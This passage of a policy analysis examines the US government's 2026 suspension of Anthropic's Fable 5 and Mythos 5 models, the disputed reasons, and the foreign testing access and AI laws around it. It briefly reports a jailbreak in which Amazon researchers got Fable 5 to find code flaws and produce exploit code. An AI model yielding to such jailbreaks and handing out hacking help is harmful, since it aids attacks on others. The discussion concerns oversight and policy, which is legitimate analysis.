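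The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge has less reason to rule on the challenge.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also raised doubts in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked whether he had followed the process of public notice and consultation between agencies that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that no other agency had conducted a review and that "is informed" letters do not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

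### The government's reasons and the objections

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Kessler told the committee that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Officials told Axios that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Semafor reports a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

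The worry about jailbreaking applies to Fable 5 rather than Mythos 5, because the partners in Project Glasswing already had Mythos 5 without its safeguards on hacking. The worry about an unsuitable partner applies to Mythos 5. Together, the two worries would explain why the directive covered both models, but the government published no evidence for either when it imposed the directive.

Anthropic responded to the first in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, no developer could release a new model. Spencer Fane describes the jailbreak as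 somewhat more serious, since Amazon's researchers also obtained code that demonstrated exploits. According to the same account, Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce those results.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the directive. More than 80 security executives signed the open letter asking the government to lift it. Many of these people, including Stamos, who works for an AI security company, have an interest in keeping good models available. They are still well qualified to judge whether a jailbreak that finds a few known flaws is alarming, but less qualified to judge the suspicion about China, because they could not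 see whatever intelligence the government had.

### The case for leaving the decision to a government

If it is wrong for a private company to decide alone who holds a dangerous ability, an elected government has a better claim to decide, because voters can remove its leaders, unlike Anthropic's chief executive. The government is also responsible for people who will never be Anthropic's customers but could lose access to a hospital or electricity in an attack, and it earns nothing from selling the model. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, writing in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so under a law with a fair and transparent process.

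A government's intelligence agencies might also learn things that a company vetting partners through business registers and client references would never discover, such as that a foreign intelligence service is using a stolen login or that a partner's supplier works for it. An agency might be unable to warn the developer without exposing its source. In that case some secrecy is unavoidable, and a letter without reasons may sometimes be the best officials can do.

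Speed matters too. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis, argues that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that each day without Fable 5 does 1 unit of harm to its users, and each day with it would do 20 units of harm to the victims of attacks if the jailbreak is as bad as officials fear. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if officials see more than a 1 in 20 chance that the jailbreak is that bad, even if they think it unlikely.

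But the 20 units can include only harm that attackers could not do with another model. If GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws for anyone who asks, the figure drops close to zero, and the shutdown would not be justified even if the jailbreak were certain. That is why Anthropic and Stamos repeatedly raised what other models could do. Testers can check within days whether other models find the same flaws, so the argument for stopping first supports a brief suspension of Fable 5 much better than one of 18 days.

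The democratic argument is also stronger for laws than for letters to companies. Congress passed the 2018 act but has never voted on whether the Commerce Department may switch off a public AI model. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

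Governments also have conflicts of interest. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the decision. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government with a say over early access could use it against companies it has quarrelled with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The government restricted OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic, which is evidence that the directive was not purely retaliation. Officials treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before the launch instead of forcing a shutdown after it, but they may simply have learned from the first case.

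### American control since July

In July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in Project Glasswing and Daybreak, under a programme called Gold Eagle (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). An official replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

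Both accounts may be accurate, since a developer could be legally free to refuse a request and still agree because of what happened to Anthropic on 12 June. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

The administration finished designing the voluntary review in early August. It covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). On safety grounds, it should cover open-weight models first, since nobody can recall published weights. Their exclusion is easier to explain by the limits of US influence, since the strongest open-weight models in AISI's July comparison were Chinese and the US government can't ask their makers to wait 30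 days.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House still had not published the rules in September. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours the large companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom have not. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. It is less clear why the procedure has to be secret, including who decides, how long they have, and how a company can object.

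The government's role in Specialized Access, the top level of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, is more openly acknowledged. Officials' knowledge is clearly useful here, because they are more likely than Anthropic to know who has authority to test a power grid.

### Foreign testers and governments

A rule against foreign access also affects the foreign governments that test American models. As worded, the June directive barred everyone outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) shows that the institute was running security tests on Mythos 5 in July, after the controls had ended.

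In September the UK AI Security Institute's access became less certain. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done this. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that the request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official defended the request, saying that the companies are American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

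The request concerned only the order in which the two governments would test, but a developer with a launch date may not wait for a second round, so the government that goes second may not get to test before release at all. The public would then lose evidence from a tester that neither sells the models nor answers to the government controlling them. The break had ended by November, when the institute was among the outside groups that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 before its release.

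The European Union waited longer. PPC Land reports that the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos. The directive followed 11 days later, but it can explain only part of the delay, since the controls lasted 18 days and ENISA did not have Mythos 5 until September. Semafor reports that European officials and other American allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

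### What the laws on AI say about withholding a model

The US government acted under laws that have no provisions specific to AI models. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law specifically about AI models, but none of these laws requires a developer to offer its model to anyone in particular.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in letting a government stop a release. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to such a model to evaluate it, and to require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it within the EU. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission could not have used these powers to get a German bank access to Mythos Preview.

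California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but does not let state officials block a release. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Giving a model to outsiders for their own use counts as deployment unless they mainly help develop or evaluate it. Giving a restricted model to a bank to search its own software for flaws would therefore probably require a report, even if the public never gets the model. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, including models they withhold completely.

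New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left the ban out.
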